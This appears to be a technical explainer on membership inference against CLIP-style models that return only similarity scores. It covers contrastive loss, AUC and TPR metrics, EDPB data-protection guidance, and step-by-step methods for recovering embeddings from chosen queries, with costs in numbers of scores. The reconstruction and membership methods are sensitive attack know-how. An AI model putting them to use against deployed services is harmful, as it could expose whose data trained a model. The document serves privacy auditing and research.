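# Membership inference against CLIP-style models that return only a similarity score

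## How CLIP scores an image and a caption, and what membership inference asks

Membership inference means trying to determine from a trained machine-learning model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. Researchers have tried it on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model OpenAI released in 2021 that measures how well a text fits an image. An operator can offer such a model as a service that takes an image and a caption and returns only a single similarity score. Training consists largely of raising this score for the pairs in the training data, so a high score could be a sign that a pair was among them. The reliability of that sign matters to people whose photographs are online and to the authorities that enforce data-protection law.

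### Two encoders and a score

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of the same size. CLIP then treats each list as a vector and scales it to length one. The result is the embedding of the image or the text. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, also called their cosine similarity, and is computed by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. In principle it runs from −1 to 1, but CLIP models tend to return something near 0.3 for an ordinary photograph and a fitting caption.

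Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original CLIP on about 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. Training went through these in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within a batch, the training program scores every image against every caption. It counts the caption that came with an image as right and all the others as wrong. The contrastive loss (InfoNCE) measures how badly the model does at this matching. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of image $i$ with caption $j$, $B$ for the number of pairs in the batch and $\tau$ for a small constant, the temperature. The image-to-text half of the loss is then

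$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The fraction is a softmax: it turns the scores of one image against all the captions into positive shares that add up to one. When the true caption has nearly the whole share, its logarithm is close to zero and so is the loss. In the text-to-image half each caption is compared with all the images instead, and the full loss is the average of the two halves, hence "symmetric":

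$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} + L_{\text{text}\to\text{image}}\right)$$

Cosines lie close together, so CLIP divides them by a small number, the temperature, to spread them out. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but kept it from falling below 0.01.

A batch of three pairs is enough to see the mechanism. The scores below are invented.

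| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| photo of the bicycle | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| photo of the soup | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

Dividing the three scores in the dog photo's row by the temperature, 0.07, gives 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the true caption gets a share of 54.6/64.7, or 0.84. The image-to-text loss for this pair is −log 0.84, about 0.17. The text-to-image loss uses the first column, where 0.28, 0.21 and 0.07 become 4, 3 and 1. The dog photo gets a share of 0.71, so the loss is 0.35. This pair contributes the average of the two losses, 0.26.

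Training changes the weights of both encoders to lower the loss. If $p$ is the true caption's share, the slope of the image-to-text loss with respect to the true score is $-(1-p)/\tau$, here about −2.2. The slopes for the two wrong captions are positive, 1.6 and 0.6. So the update pushes the dog image's score with its own caption up and its scores with the bicycle and soup captions down. If the true score rose from 0.28 to 0.35 and the others stayed the same, the image-to-text loss would drop from 0.17 to 0.07. The slopes shrink toward zero as $p$ approaches 1. At a temperature of 0.01, the scores in the dog's row would already give the true caption a share above 0.999999, so the slopes would be close to zero and training would barely change those scores.

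The attacks in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models* (Ko, Jin and colleagues, 2023) rely on the idea that pairs in the training set may score higher than others, because training maximises the similarity between their images and captions. But the encoders also learn what dogs and beaches look like in general, which also raises the score of a dog photograph outside the training set when it is paired with its own caption. Only the part of a pair's score that comes from that pair having been in the training set can reveal membership.

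### Where people meet the score

The best-known use of CLIP is zero-shot classification, sorting images into classes without training a classifier for them. The user writes one text per class, such as "an image of a horse" and "an image of a dog", gets the image's score with each, and picks the class with the highest score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so a service that returns only one score at a time is enough. Radford and colleagues found that "a photo of a cat" often works better as the text than "cat" alone.

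Bare scores are also used in other settings. An image search engine can rank pictures by their similarity to a user's query and return the score with each result. People who test captioning software use CLIPScore, which is the cosine similarity with negative values set to zero and the rest multiplied by a constant. People who build training sets use the score to filter data. In *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, Gomez (2026) kept the top 40% of a web collection by CLIP score and trained new models on those pairs. The collection's published metadata list each pair's image address, text and CLIP similarity score.

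Generative vision-language models, such as LLaVA, take a picture and a question and write an answer. An attacker can study the words of that answer, or the probability the model assigned to each word if the operator reveals it, and researchers have designed separate membership attacks around such signals. A CLIP-style model returns only a similarity score for an image and a caption. Success rates from one kind of model do not carry over to the other.

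### The membership game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker. For CLIP it goes like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set of image-caption pairs from some large source and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a pair at random from the training set, a member. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh pair from the same source, one that is not in the training set, a non-member.
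3. The attacker receives the pair but not the result of the toss.
4. The attacker may query the model, may draw further pairs from the source, and then answers "member" or "non-member".
5. The attacker wins if the answer is right.

Random guessing is correct half the time. In practice, an attacker computes a number for the pair, called an attack score, and answers "member" when it exceeds a threshold. With CLIP, the attack score can be the similarity score itself. Some services also provide embeddings or the model's weights, which give the attacker more to work with.

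Step 2 requires both kinds of pair to come from the same source. If the non-members came from somewhere else, the attacker could win by recognising the source, without querying the model. Gomez requires a shared source for any sound evaluation, and most earlier work on CLIP did not meet this condition.

The game also concerns only one particular image-caption pair. A second photograph of the same person belongs to a different pair, which may be in the training data even if the first is not. Identity inference is the task of determining whether the developers used any data about a given person to train the model. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for models of this type.

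*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) treats membership inference as a hypothesis test, in which the null hypothesis is that the example was not in the training set and the attacker looks for evidence against it. For ordinary classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed classes, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the success of a leading attack depends strongly on the ratio between the model's loss on unseen data and its loss on training data. If a model does about as well on new examples as on training examples, the attacker has little evidence to use.

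To run the game, researchers have to know which pairs are members. OpenAI has not published its 400 million pairs, so most experiments use models that others trained on public collections. Much of the text in these collections is alt text, the description that a website attaches to an image.

| Dataset | Approximate size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 400 million pairs | images and alt text from web pages of 2014 to 2021, filtered by CLIP score |
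| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion pairs | the English-language part of a later and larger LAION collection |
| CC3M (Conceptual Captions) | 3.3 million pairs | web images with cleaned alt text, general words standing in for names |
| CC12M | 12 million pairs | a larger sister of CC3M with looser filters |
| MSCOCO | 600,000 pairs | everyday scenes with captions by paid annotators |
| CommonPool (large version), from the DataComp project | 1.3 billion pairs | unfiltered web images and alt text, faces blurred on download |

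An attacker could use differences like those in the last column to tell one source from another. For example, an annotator's sentence about a kitchen reads differently from a shop's alt text.

### Measuring an attack

Papers on CLIP usually report two numbers. One is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member gets a higher attack score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose four members score 0.34, 0.31, 0.27 and 0.25, and four non-members score 0.36, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20. The member has the higher score in 11 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 11/16, or about 0.69, which is better than guessing. But an attacker who wants to avoid labeling any non-member as a member has to set the threshold at 0.36 or above, and finds no members because the highest score belongs to a non-member.

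The TPR at 1% FPR (true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate) is the share of members an attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the evaluator sets the threshold so that exactly ten non-members score above it, then counts the members above it. Guessing would identify ten members, or 1%. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an attack with an AUC of 0.75 identifies about 85.

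That may still be too few to act on. If a photographer checks 100,000 pictures with this attack and 1,000 of them were in the training set, the 1% threshold flags about 85 of those 1,000 and about 990 of the rest, so fewer than one in twelve flagged pictures were in the training set.

Carlini and colleagues report a worse result from a real attack. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and labelled every example with a low loss a member. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but it could reliably identify only non-members. It was right about all of the 1% of examples with the highest loss, which it labelled non-members. Among the 1% with the lowest loss, the strongest candidates for membership, it was right only 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members.

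An attack with an AUC barely above 0.5 can still completely breach some users' privacy, for example by identifying one user in a thousand with certainty and guessing about the rest. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 0.1% or lower. Papers on CLIP customarily use 1%, which is lenient by that standard.

### Privacy, audits and the law

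Membership alone can reveal private information. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that if a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis. Knowing that a picture was among 400 million scraped from the web reveals little about anyone, beyond the fact that the picture was online. The direct harm is therefore greater for a CLIP-style model further trained on a narrow and sensitive collection, such as scans with their reports, than for the general models used in most experiments so far.

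For web-scale models, the stronger motive is auditing. Ko et al. and Hintersdorf et al. both suggest that individuals could use such attacks to find out whether a company has trained on their data, and then demand that the company delete it under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Developers also audit their own models, and according to Carlini et al., membership inference is by far the most common technique for doing so because it requires no change to the training process.

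People disagree about whether the result could serve as proof against a company. Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argued in 2024 that it cannot, because nobody outside the company can establish the false-positive rate without knowing how the same model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the data.

Regulators have also considered what developers must show about models trained on personal data. In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR's application consistent across Europe, when such a model counts as anonymous and so falls outside the regulation. The Board replied in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that there is no general presumption that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and that authorities have to decide case by case.

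In its reasoning, the Board gives membership inference as an example of what people may be able to infer from a model "in realistic scenarios". Before an authority accepts that a model is anonymous, it should at least have sufficient evidence that nobody using reasonable means can extract personal data from the model, and that no output relates to the people whose data went into the training. The likelihood of obtaining personal data, by extraction or by queries, has to be "insignificant" for any data subject. The Board lists membership inference among the attacks a developer could test against, but warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance to that attack only. It also wants the developer's documentation to cover such attacks and the test results.

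The Board did not specify what success rate counts as "insignificant", and it did not rule that a successful membership attack is enough by itself to make a model personal data. But because the standard has to hold for any data subject, true-positive rates at very low false-positive rates suit it better than an AUC, which is an average. An operator also cannot rely only on having a narrow interface, because the Board asks that the evaluation consider direct access to the model as well. It does allow the level of testing to differ between a public model and one that only employees can reach.

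Two drafts of 7 July 2026 add to this. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) confirm that the GDPR applies when scraping collects personal data, often without the knowledge of the people concerned. The guidelines are about training generative AI, so a CLIP-style model on its own is outside their focus, even if its training data was also scraped from the web.

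The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are open for comment until 30 October and are meant to replace the 2014 guidance that the opinion on AI models drew on. According to *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another under the draft, depending on what each can realistically do with it. If authorities apply that to models, whether a model counts as anonymous could differ between an operator who holds the weights and a customer who receives only similarity scores. For the customer, it would depend on how much the scores reveal.

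## What the attacker learns from scores, embeddings and gradients

How much an attacker can learn about the training data depends on what the service returns and who picks the inputs. Researchers tend to call any attack that works without the model's weights "black-box". For CLIP, that term covers services that return one similarity score per image-text pair and services that return the two embeddings behind the score, each several hundred numbers long. Some published attacks work with only similarity scores, while others need the embeddings or millions of extra scores to make up for not having them.

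### Five levels of access

*White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) separates three kinds of black-box access to ordinary classifiers. The attacker sees the predicted class alone, the loss on the correct class, or the model's output for every class. CLIP has no fixed classes because the user supplies the captions, so its levels of access are different.

| Access | What the attacker supplies | What the attacker gets |
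|---|---|---|
| One score | one given image-caption pair | its similarity score |
| Chosen scores | any images and captions, as often as the operator allows | one score per pair |
| Softmax probabilities | an image and a list of captions | a share for each caption, adding up to one |
| Embeddings | an image or a text | its vector of length one |
| Weights and gradients | inputs to a copy of the model | everything the model computes, including derivatives |

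Score-only access covers the first two rows. The scores published in a web collection's metadata belong in the first row, since a reader cannot request any others. An interface that accepts any image and any text belongs in the second, even if the operator expects each customer to ask about a few ordinary pairs.

Ko and colleagues assume a service that returns the embeddings of the image and the caption, but two of their three attacks use the embeddings only to compute similarity scores. The cosine similarity attack compares one score with a threshold. The augmentation-enhanced attack also scores altered copies of the image against the same caption. The third, the weakly supervised attack, trains a classifier on the embeddings themselves.

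In *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, Webster and Furon (2025) state explicitly that their attacker receives only the score. They try to find the names of people in photographs, and their identity inference tests allow 20,000 scores per photograph. They build on an earlier identity attack by Hintersdorf and colleagues. That attack uses only which name scores highest with each photograph, so it would work equally well with softmax probabilities.

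*Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes UMID, a method that needs gradients even though its queries are text-only. The auditor supplies a text, such as a name, but no photograph. UMID then changes a random starting image step by step until it matches the text, following the gradient of the similarity at each step. Cheng and colleagues call this setting "gray-box" and have in mind a regulator who holds the weights but may not handle people's photographs. A customer who receives only scores cannot run the method as they describe it.

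Such a customer also cannot directly use two other methods that Gomez discusses. Liu and colleagues' method measures the similarity between the embeddings of two altered copies of the same image, but an image-text service does not compare images with each other. Monte Carlo dropout averages a pair's score over 50 runs of the model, with a different random fifth of certain internal values set to zero in each run. Only someone with the model's weights can do this.

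### Scores and the contrastive loss

Most membership attacks on classifiers start from the loss, since that is what training lowers. A CLIP-style service returns something slightly different. The image-to-text loss of pair $i$ can be rewritten as

$$\ell_i = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{(s_{ij}-s_{ii})/\tau}\Big)$$

where $s_{ii}$ is the pair's own score, $s_{ij}$ is the image's score with another caption in the batch, and $\tau$ is the temperature. One score gives the attacker $s_{ii}$ and none of the others. In the invented batch of three pairs above, the dog photo and the bicycle photo both score 0.28 with their own captions. Their image-to-text losses are 0.17 and 0.35, because "a dog on a beach" fits the bicycle photo fairly well. An attacker who sees only the two scores cannot tell these pairs apart.

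A pair's loss in CLIP training depends on the other pairs in its batch. The original CLIP compared each image with 32,767 wrong captions at a time, and training programs usually shuffle the data between passes, so the wrong captions change. The attacker can therefore estimate only a typical loss. If they can choose which images and captions to score, they can estimate the wrong captions' contribution by scoring the image with a sample of captions, averaging the exponentials of the temperature-scaled scores, and multiplying by the number of wrong captions in a training batch. The text-to-image half of the loss requires the same calculation with a sample of other images. With $m$ captions and $m$ images, the attacker needs $2m+1$ scores per pair, including the pair's own score, and has to know or guess the temperature and the batch size.

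A small temperature makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose an image's scores with wrong captions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the temperature is 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed. The average of the exponentials then comes mostly from captions that score around three standard deviations (0.09) above the mean. Only about one caption in 740 scores that high, so a random sample of 100 captions contains none 87% of the time, and the attacker usually underestimates the loss. Using thousands of captions per image would help. Using the same captions for every image would also help, because some of the error would then be common to all the pairs and would not change their order.

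SigLIP, a later family of image-text models from Google, avoids most of this. Its sigmoid loss treats every combination of image and caption in the batch as a separate yes-or-no question, and the term for a matching pair is

$$\ell_{+} = \log\big(1+e^{-(a\,s_{ii}+b)}\big)$$

with two constants $a$ and $b$ that training sets for the whole model. This term depends on one score alone. It falls whenever the score rises, so ranking pairs by score is the same as ranking them by this part of the loss, and the attacker does not have to know the constants. The wrong captions still influence training through terms of their own, but they do not enter this one.

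### What softmax probabilities leave out

Zero-shot classifiers often return probabilities instead of scores. If an image's shares for captions $j$ and $k$ are $p_j$ and $p_k$, then

$$s_j - s_k = \tau \log\frac{p_j}{p_k}$$

so the probabilities give every difference between scores, provided the attacker knows the temperature. They do not give the level. The dog photo's scores of 0.28, 0.14 and 0.07 produce shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and scores of 0.38, 0.24 and 0.17 would produce exactly the same shares. An attack that labels every pair above a fixed score a member therefore cannot run on probabilities.

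An attacker can partly work around this by putting the same neutral caption, such as "an image", in every list and measuring how much higher the tested caption scores. This difference is not the same attack score as the raw similarity, so success rates measured with one may not hold for the other. Rounding also removes more information from probabilities than from similarities. At a temperature of 0.01, a caption that scores 0.15 below the best one gets about three ten-millionths of the best one's probability, which a service that prints four decimals would show as zero.

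### Recovering an embedding from scores

An embedding contains far more information than a single score. The image encoder ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, produces embeddings of $d = 512$ numbers. But an attacker who gets scores for enough chosen inputs can reconstruct most of the information in the embeddings. The steps below are calculated for CLIP, not tested in an experiment, though researchers have published the same steps for language models and closely related ones for face recognition.

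Suppose the attacker picks 512 captions and keeps them fixed. These are the anchors. Write $t_1,\dots,t_d$ for their embeddings and $u$ for the embedding of an image. The image's score with anchor $k$ is the inner product of $t_k$ and $u$, so the whole list of scores is

$$s = A\,u$$

where $A$ is the matrix whose rows are the anchors' embeddings. If the anchors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then $A$ has an inverse and $u = A^{-1}s$. The list of scores contains everything the embedding does. The attacker does not know $A$ and so cannot calculate $u$, but $A$ is the same for every image. The attacker has all the images' embeddings in one unknown system of coordinates, in other words up to an invertible linear map, at a cost of 512 scores per image.

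The attacker can estimate the number of embedding dimensions, here 512, from the scores. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem for language models, which multiply an internal vector by a large matrix to get a score for every possible next word. The method collects many lists of these scores and counts the independent directions they span. It found 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, which has 2,048 internal dimensions. For CLIP, 600 captions and 600 images would be enough, and the 360,000 scores should show 512 independent directions. A lower count would mean that the embeddings do not use all their dimensions, as with GPT-2 Small, where the method found 757 of 768.

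If the attacker knows the anchors' embeddings, $A$ is no longer secret and 512 scores give the image's exact embedding. This could happen if an operator takes a public CLIP model and retrains only the image encoder on private pictures, leaving the text encoder unchanged. A closely related attack applies to face recognition systems, which store a vector for each enrolled person, called a template, and compare new photographs with it. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) assumes that the attacker can run the system's feature extractor and therefore knows the submitted vectors. With cosine scores, $d$ independent attempts then give $d$ linear equations for the template. The paper credits the idea of solving for a template this way to Mohanty and colleagues, whose work came before deep learning took over the field.

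The choice of probes mattered a great deal. When Rahimi and colleagues took probes from the main directions in which real face vectors vary, about 50 scores brought the error below 1%. With random vectors and the same kind of equation solving, the error was still around 0.14 after 500 scores. Face templates evidently occupy a small part of their 512-dimensional space. If CLIP's image embeddings do too, an attacker could approximate one well with far fewer than 512 anchors.

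Even accept-or-reject answers can be enough to reconstruct a biometric template if the attacker can submit any vector. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) reports recovering almost exact templates after a little over 10,000 such answers, by searching for the points where rejection turns into acceptance. A CLIP service takes images and texts, not vectors, so its customers cannot choose embeddings this freely.

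### What a classifier can do with unknown coordinates

For the weakly supervised attack, the unknown coordinates may be good enough. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. For any such classifier on $u$ there is another on $s$ that gives the same answers, because

$$w\cdot u = \big((A^{-1})^{\top}w\big)\cdot s$$

A neural network can also absorb the unknown matrix $A$ into its first layer, so the attacker can train directly on the lists of scores without working out $A$.

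The attack also uses the caption's embedding, which requires scoring the caption against 512 fixed images and brings the total to 1,024 scores per pair. Ko and colleagues tried between 10,000 and 90,000 known non-members. With 10,000 known non-members and 10,000 presumed members, the attacker needs about 20 million scores to train the classifier and 1,024 more for each pair tested.

The equivalence holds for what a classifier can represent, but training on the scores may still go worse. If $A$ shrinks some directions almost to zero, standard training methods learn slowly from them, and any noise in the scores obscures them. Rescaling the lists of scores so that they vary equally in every direction fixes the slow learning but not the noise. An invertible map is not enough for methods that rely on distances between embeddings, such as looking for an image's nearest neighbours, because the map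 distorts distances.

### From an invertible map to a rotation

The attacker has one more fact to work with, which is that every embedding has length one. Putting $u = A^{-1}s$ into $u\cdot u = 1$ gives

$$s^{\top} S\, s = 1, \qquad S = (AA^{\top})^{-1}$$

The embeddings lie on a sphere, the map $A$ turns it into an ellipsoid, and $S$ describes the ellipsoid's shape. The attacker knows $s$ for each image, so each image gives one linear equation in the entries of $S$. As a symmetric matrix, $S$ has $d(d+1)/2 = 131{,}328$ distinct entries, so the attacker needs at least that many images. At 512 scores per image, that is about 67 million scores, or just under eight days at 100 scores a second.

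Once $S$ is known, the attacker factors it as $S = M^{\top}M$ and multiplies each list of scores $s$ by $M$. The result $Ms$ is the embedding $u$ after an unknown rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This transformation is the same for all images and preserves lengths and angles, so the attacker can compare any two images.

With $d = 2$ the steps fit on a few lines. Two anchors and three images give these scores:

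| | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Image 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Image 3 | 0.6 | 1 |

Let $a$ and $c$ be the diagonal entries of $S$ and $b$ the off-diagonal entry. Image 2 gives $0.64c = 1$, so $c = 1.5625$. Images 1 and 3 give $a + 1.2b + 0.36c = 1$ and $0.36a + 1.2b + c = 1$, so $a = 1.5625$ and $b = -0.9375$. The similarity of images 1 and 3 is image 1's list of scores times $S$ times image 3's list, which is 0.6. The similarity of images 1 and 2, computed the same way, is zero. The attacker gets both similarities even though the service never compared two images. Inverting $S$ also gives the similarity of the two anchor captions, which is also 0.6.

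An attacker cannot recover the remaining rotation from any number of scores, because rotating all of CLIP's image and text embeddings together would leave every score the same. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) makes the same point about language models, whose last step before the output matrix typically gives the internal vector a fixed length.

In an appendix to the language-model paper, Carlini and colleagues describe this second step and report that it worked on Pythia-14M, a very small model. They need $h+1$ more equations than the count above, where $h$ is the number of internal dimensions, because their ellipsoid, unlike CLIP's, does not have to be centred on zero. They call the method prohibitive for large models, some of which have more than 1,000 dimensions, because the computing time grows with the sixth power of $h$. Computation is less of an obstacle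 at 512 dimensions, where the system of equations takes up about 138 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a large server. The number of queries and the precision of the scores limit the attack more.

Services that compare images with images let an attacker recover embeddings up to a rotation from far fewer scores. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, studied commercial face-recognition services, which return a confidence value for two photographs that an attacker can convert into a cosine. The table of all cosines among $d$ faces equals $A^{\top}A$, where the columns of $A$ are now the faces' templates, and factoring this table gives the templates up to a rotation. For $d = 512$ that takes 130,816 scores, about a five-hundredth of the 67 million. Each further face takes $d$ scores. They estimate that their whole attack, which also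 searches for faces that match many people, costs at most $100. If the operator of a CLIP-style model adds an image-to-image search that returns scores, an attacker can use the same method there.

Softmax probabilities would also work in principle. With 513 captions, the attacker gets 512 score differences per image, which is enough for the first step if the differences between the anchors' embeddings are independent. The second step then recovers the temperature and the absolute level of the scores, which softmax removes, because the anchors' embeddings also have length one. Each query returns probabilities for all the captions, so about 131,000 queries would suffice, but the service would have to return very small probabilities accurately.

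### Why the recovery is unstable

All of this assumes exact scores and well-spread embeddings. *Randomstrasse101* (2025), a collection of open problems in mathematics, notes that for random points, up to $d(d+1)/2$ of the equations for $S$ are independent. *The Spectral Distribution of Matrix Least Squares Solutions* (2026) gives the same limit. Both results are for points that follow a bell curve in every direction, and CLIP's embeddings are much less evenly spread. Image embeddings cluster in one region of the sphere and text embeddings in another, which is called the modality gap. This gap is consistent with the low scores of well-matched pairs, where a score of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees.

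When anchors point in similar directions, small errors in the scores become larger errors in the recovered embedding. Suppose there are two anchors in a plane and the service rounds scores to three decimals, so each score may be off by 0.0005. If the anchors are at right angles, each coordinate of the embedding is also off by at most 0.0005. If they are ten degrees apart, the error in one coordinate can reach 0.0057, more than eleven times as much. With 512 anchors from a crowded region, the error in some directions will probably be far larger. The attacker can look for captions that are as different from one another as possible, but the text encoder may not map any text to some parts of the space.

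The second step is harder when the image embeddings are close together. If they all had exactly the same component $c$ along some direction $m$, then $(m\cdot u)^2/c^2 = 1$ would hold for every image, just as $u\cdot u = 1$ does, and so would any weighted average of the two equations. The attacker could not tell which ellipsoid is correct, even with more images of the same kind. The modality gap brings CLIP fairly close to this case, because its image embeddings share a large component. Only small variations among the embeddings then distinguish the correct $S$ from wrong ones, and rounding or noise can hide them.

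Milder versions of this problem appear in published attacks. Paik and colleagues found that their matrix of face scores often lacked full rank because the templates were correlated, so they had to raise its smallest eigenvalues to at least $10^{-8}$. Khilar added random noise to the outputs of an artificial language model with 64 dimensions. The attack still found the correct number of dimensions at every noise level tried, but the error in the matrix, which was recovered up to a rotation, grew in proportion to the noise. Noise would probably cause larger errors with real image embeddings.

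### Gradients with respect to pixels and weights

A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes when each of its inputs changes a little. For CLIP, the inputs can be the image's pixels, the embeddings or the model's weights, and what an attacker can learn about the gradient from scores alone depends on which of these is used.

An attacker who sees only scores can estimate pixel gradients, but this takes many queries. ViT-B/32 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. To estimate the gradient by finite differences, the attacker changes one number slightly, asks for the new score, subtracts the old one and divides by the size of the change. Repeating this for every number takes 150,529 scores, including one for the unchanged image. An attack like UMID, which takes many gradient steps from several random starting images, would use about 15 million scores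 for every 100 steps. Each change must also be large enough to alter the returned score. Ordinary image files store each colour value in 256 levels, and if a change of one level moves the score by less than its last printed digit, the estimate is zero.

Attackers can usually search with fewer queries by changing many pixels at once in random directions and keeping the changes that raise the score. Paik and colleagues used this type of method to refine faces they had reconstructed. *Darker than Black-Box* (Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed faces from a recognition model using only its similarity scores. These methods don't need a full gradient, but they are designed to find an image with a high score. UMID relies on how the gradient search behaves, including how much its end points differ between runs, so a substitute search might not show the same difference between members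 and non-members.

Finite differences do not work on captions, because captions consist of separate words and word parts that an attacker cannot change by a small amount. Webster and Furon instead trained a language model to write captions. The model generates a batch of captions, CLIP scores them against a person's photographs, and the REINFORCE algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring captions more likely. This procedure needs only scores from CLIP, because the gradients it uses are those of the attacker's own model.

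An attacker cannot use finite differences to estimate gradients with respect to CLIP's weights, because that requires changing a weight and requesting the score again, and a customer cannot change the weights. The outputs don't determine the weights either. Khilar built a small network in which 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one layer could change, in suitable combinations, without affecting the output. CLIP is much larger and has a different design, but the example shows why even a perfect record of a model's outputs can leave its weights, and so its weight gradients, undetermined.

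### Whether the loss is enough

An attacker might not miss the weights at all if the loss already contained everything relevant. Sablayrolles and colleagues proved this under certain assumptions. They suppose that training involves some randomness and ends with weights $\theta$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\nu}\sum_i m_i\,\ell(\theta,z_i)\Big)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if example $z_i$ is in the training set and 0 if it is not, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\nu$ measures how random the training is. Adding an example $z$ to the training set multiplies this expression by $e^{-\ell(\theta,z)/\nu}$ and changes the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The logarithm of the ratio between the two cases, $z$ in and $z$ out, is therefore

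$$\frac{c(z)-\ell(\theta,z)}{\nu}$$

Here $c(z)$ is roughly the expected loss on $z$ for a model trained on the same data without $z$. The weights enter only through the loss on $z$, so in this setting an attacker who can see that loss and knows $c(z)$ gains nothing from seeing the weights.

The term $c(z)$ corrects for how easy an example is, since a plain photograph of a dog with a fitting caption has a low loss under any good model. Attacks that use one threshold for all examples treat $c(z)$ as a constant, including the cosine similarity attack on CLIP, which applies its threshold to scores instead of losses. To do better, the attacker needs to estimate how models not trained on the pair would score it. One or more other CLIP models could provide a rough estimate.

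Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) show in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that the earlier result does not hold for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which updates the weights on one small batch at a time. In this setting, the best possible attack does require the weights. Their own attack uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which describes how the loss curves around the trained model. A service that returns only scores or losses does not give access to the Hessian.

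CLIP also departs from the first theorem's assumption that the total loss has one separate term per example. In contrastive training, adding a pair changes the losses of the other pairs in its batch, because its caption becomes a wrong answer for their images. If we use the full contrastive loss and keep the rest of the assumption, the ratio still depends on the weights only through similarity scores. But these include the tested image's scores with training captions and the scores among other training pairs, and the attacker does not know which pairs those are. So neither result shows that one pair's score is enough. If Suri and colleagues are right, a model's weights might still reveal membership even if every score-based attack on it failed.

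### The Loss-Grad attack

Gomez's Loss-Grad attack is an attempt to use some of this additional information. For each pair, it computes the symmetric contrastive loss $L$ and its gradient with respect to the image and caption embeddings, keeping only the gradient's length, $G$. The reasoning is that training pushes the gradient of each training pair towards zero, so members should have both a lower loss and a shorter gradient than unseen pairs.

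The attacker first needs a set of pairs that are certainly non-members, for example pairs published after the model's release. From their average loss $\mu_L$ and average gradient length $\mu_G$, and the standard deviations $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_G$, the attacker computes for any other pair

$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{\mu_L-L}{\sigma_L}+\frac{\mu_G-G}{\sigma_G}\right)$$

The attacker presumes that pairs from an unlabelled collection are members if they have a high value. The attacker then trains a logistic regression, with only $L$ and $G$ as inputs, to separate these presumed members from the known non-members. On matched data, the attack did slightly better than chance.

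Gomez calls Loss-Grad a white-box attack and writes that it "requires weight access". The definition of the gradient does not bear this out. For the image-to-text half of the loss, the gradient with respect to the image's embedding $u_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_j p_j\,t_j - t_i\Big)$$

where $t_j$ are the embeddings of the captions in the batch and $p_j$ their softmax shares. It is the average of the captions' embeddings, weighted by their shares, minus the embedding of the true caption, divided by the temperature. The text-to-image half uses the same ingredients with images and captions exchanged. An attacker who receives embeddings can choose a batch of other pairs, work out the shares and calculate $G$ with no weights at all, apart from the temperature. Weights would become necessary if an implementation took the gradient at an earlier layer of the network.

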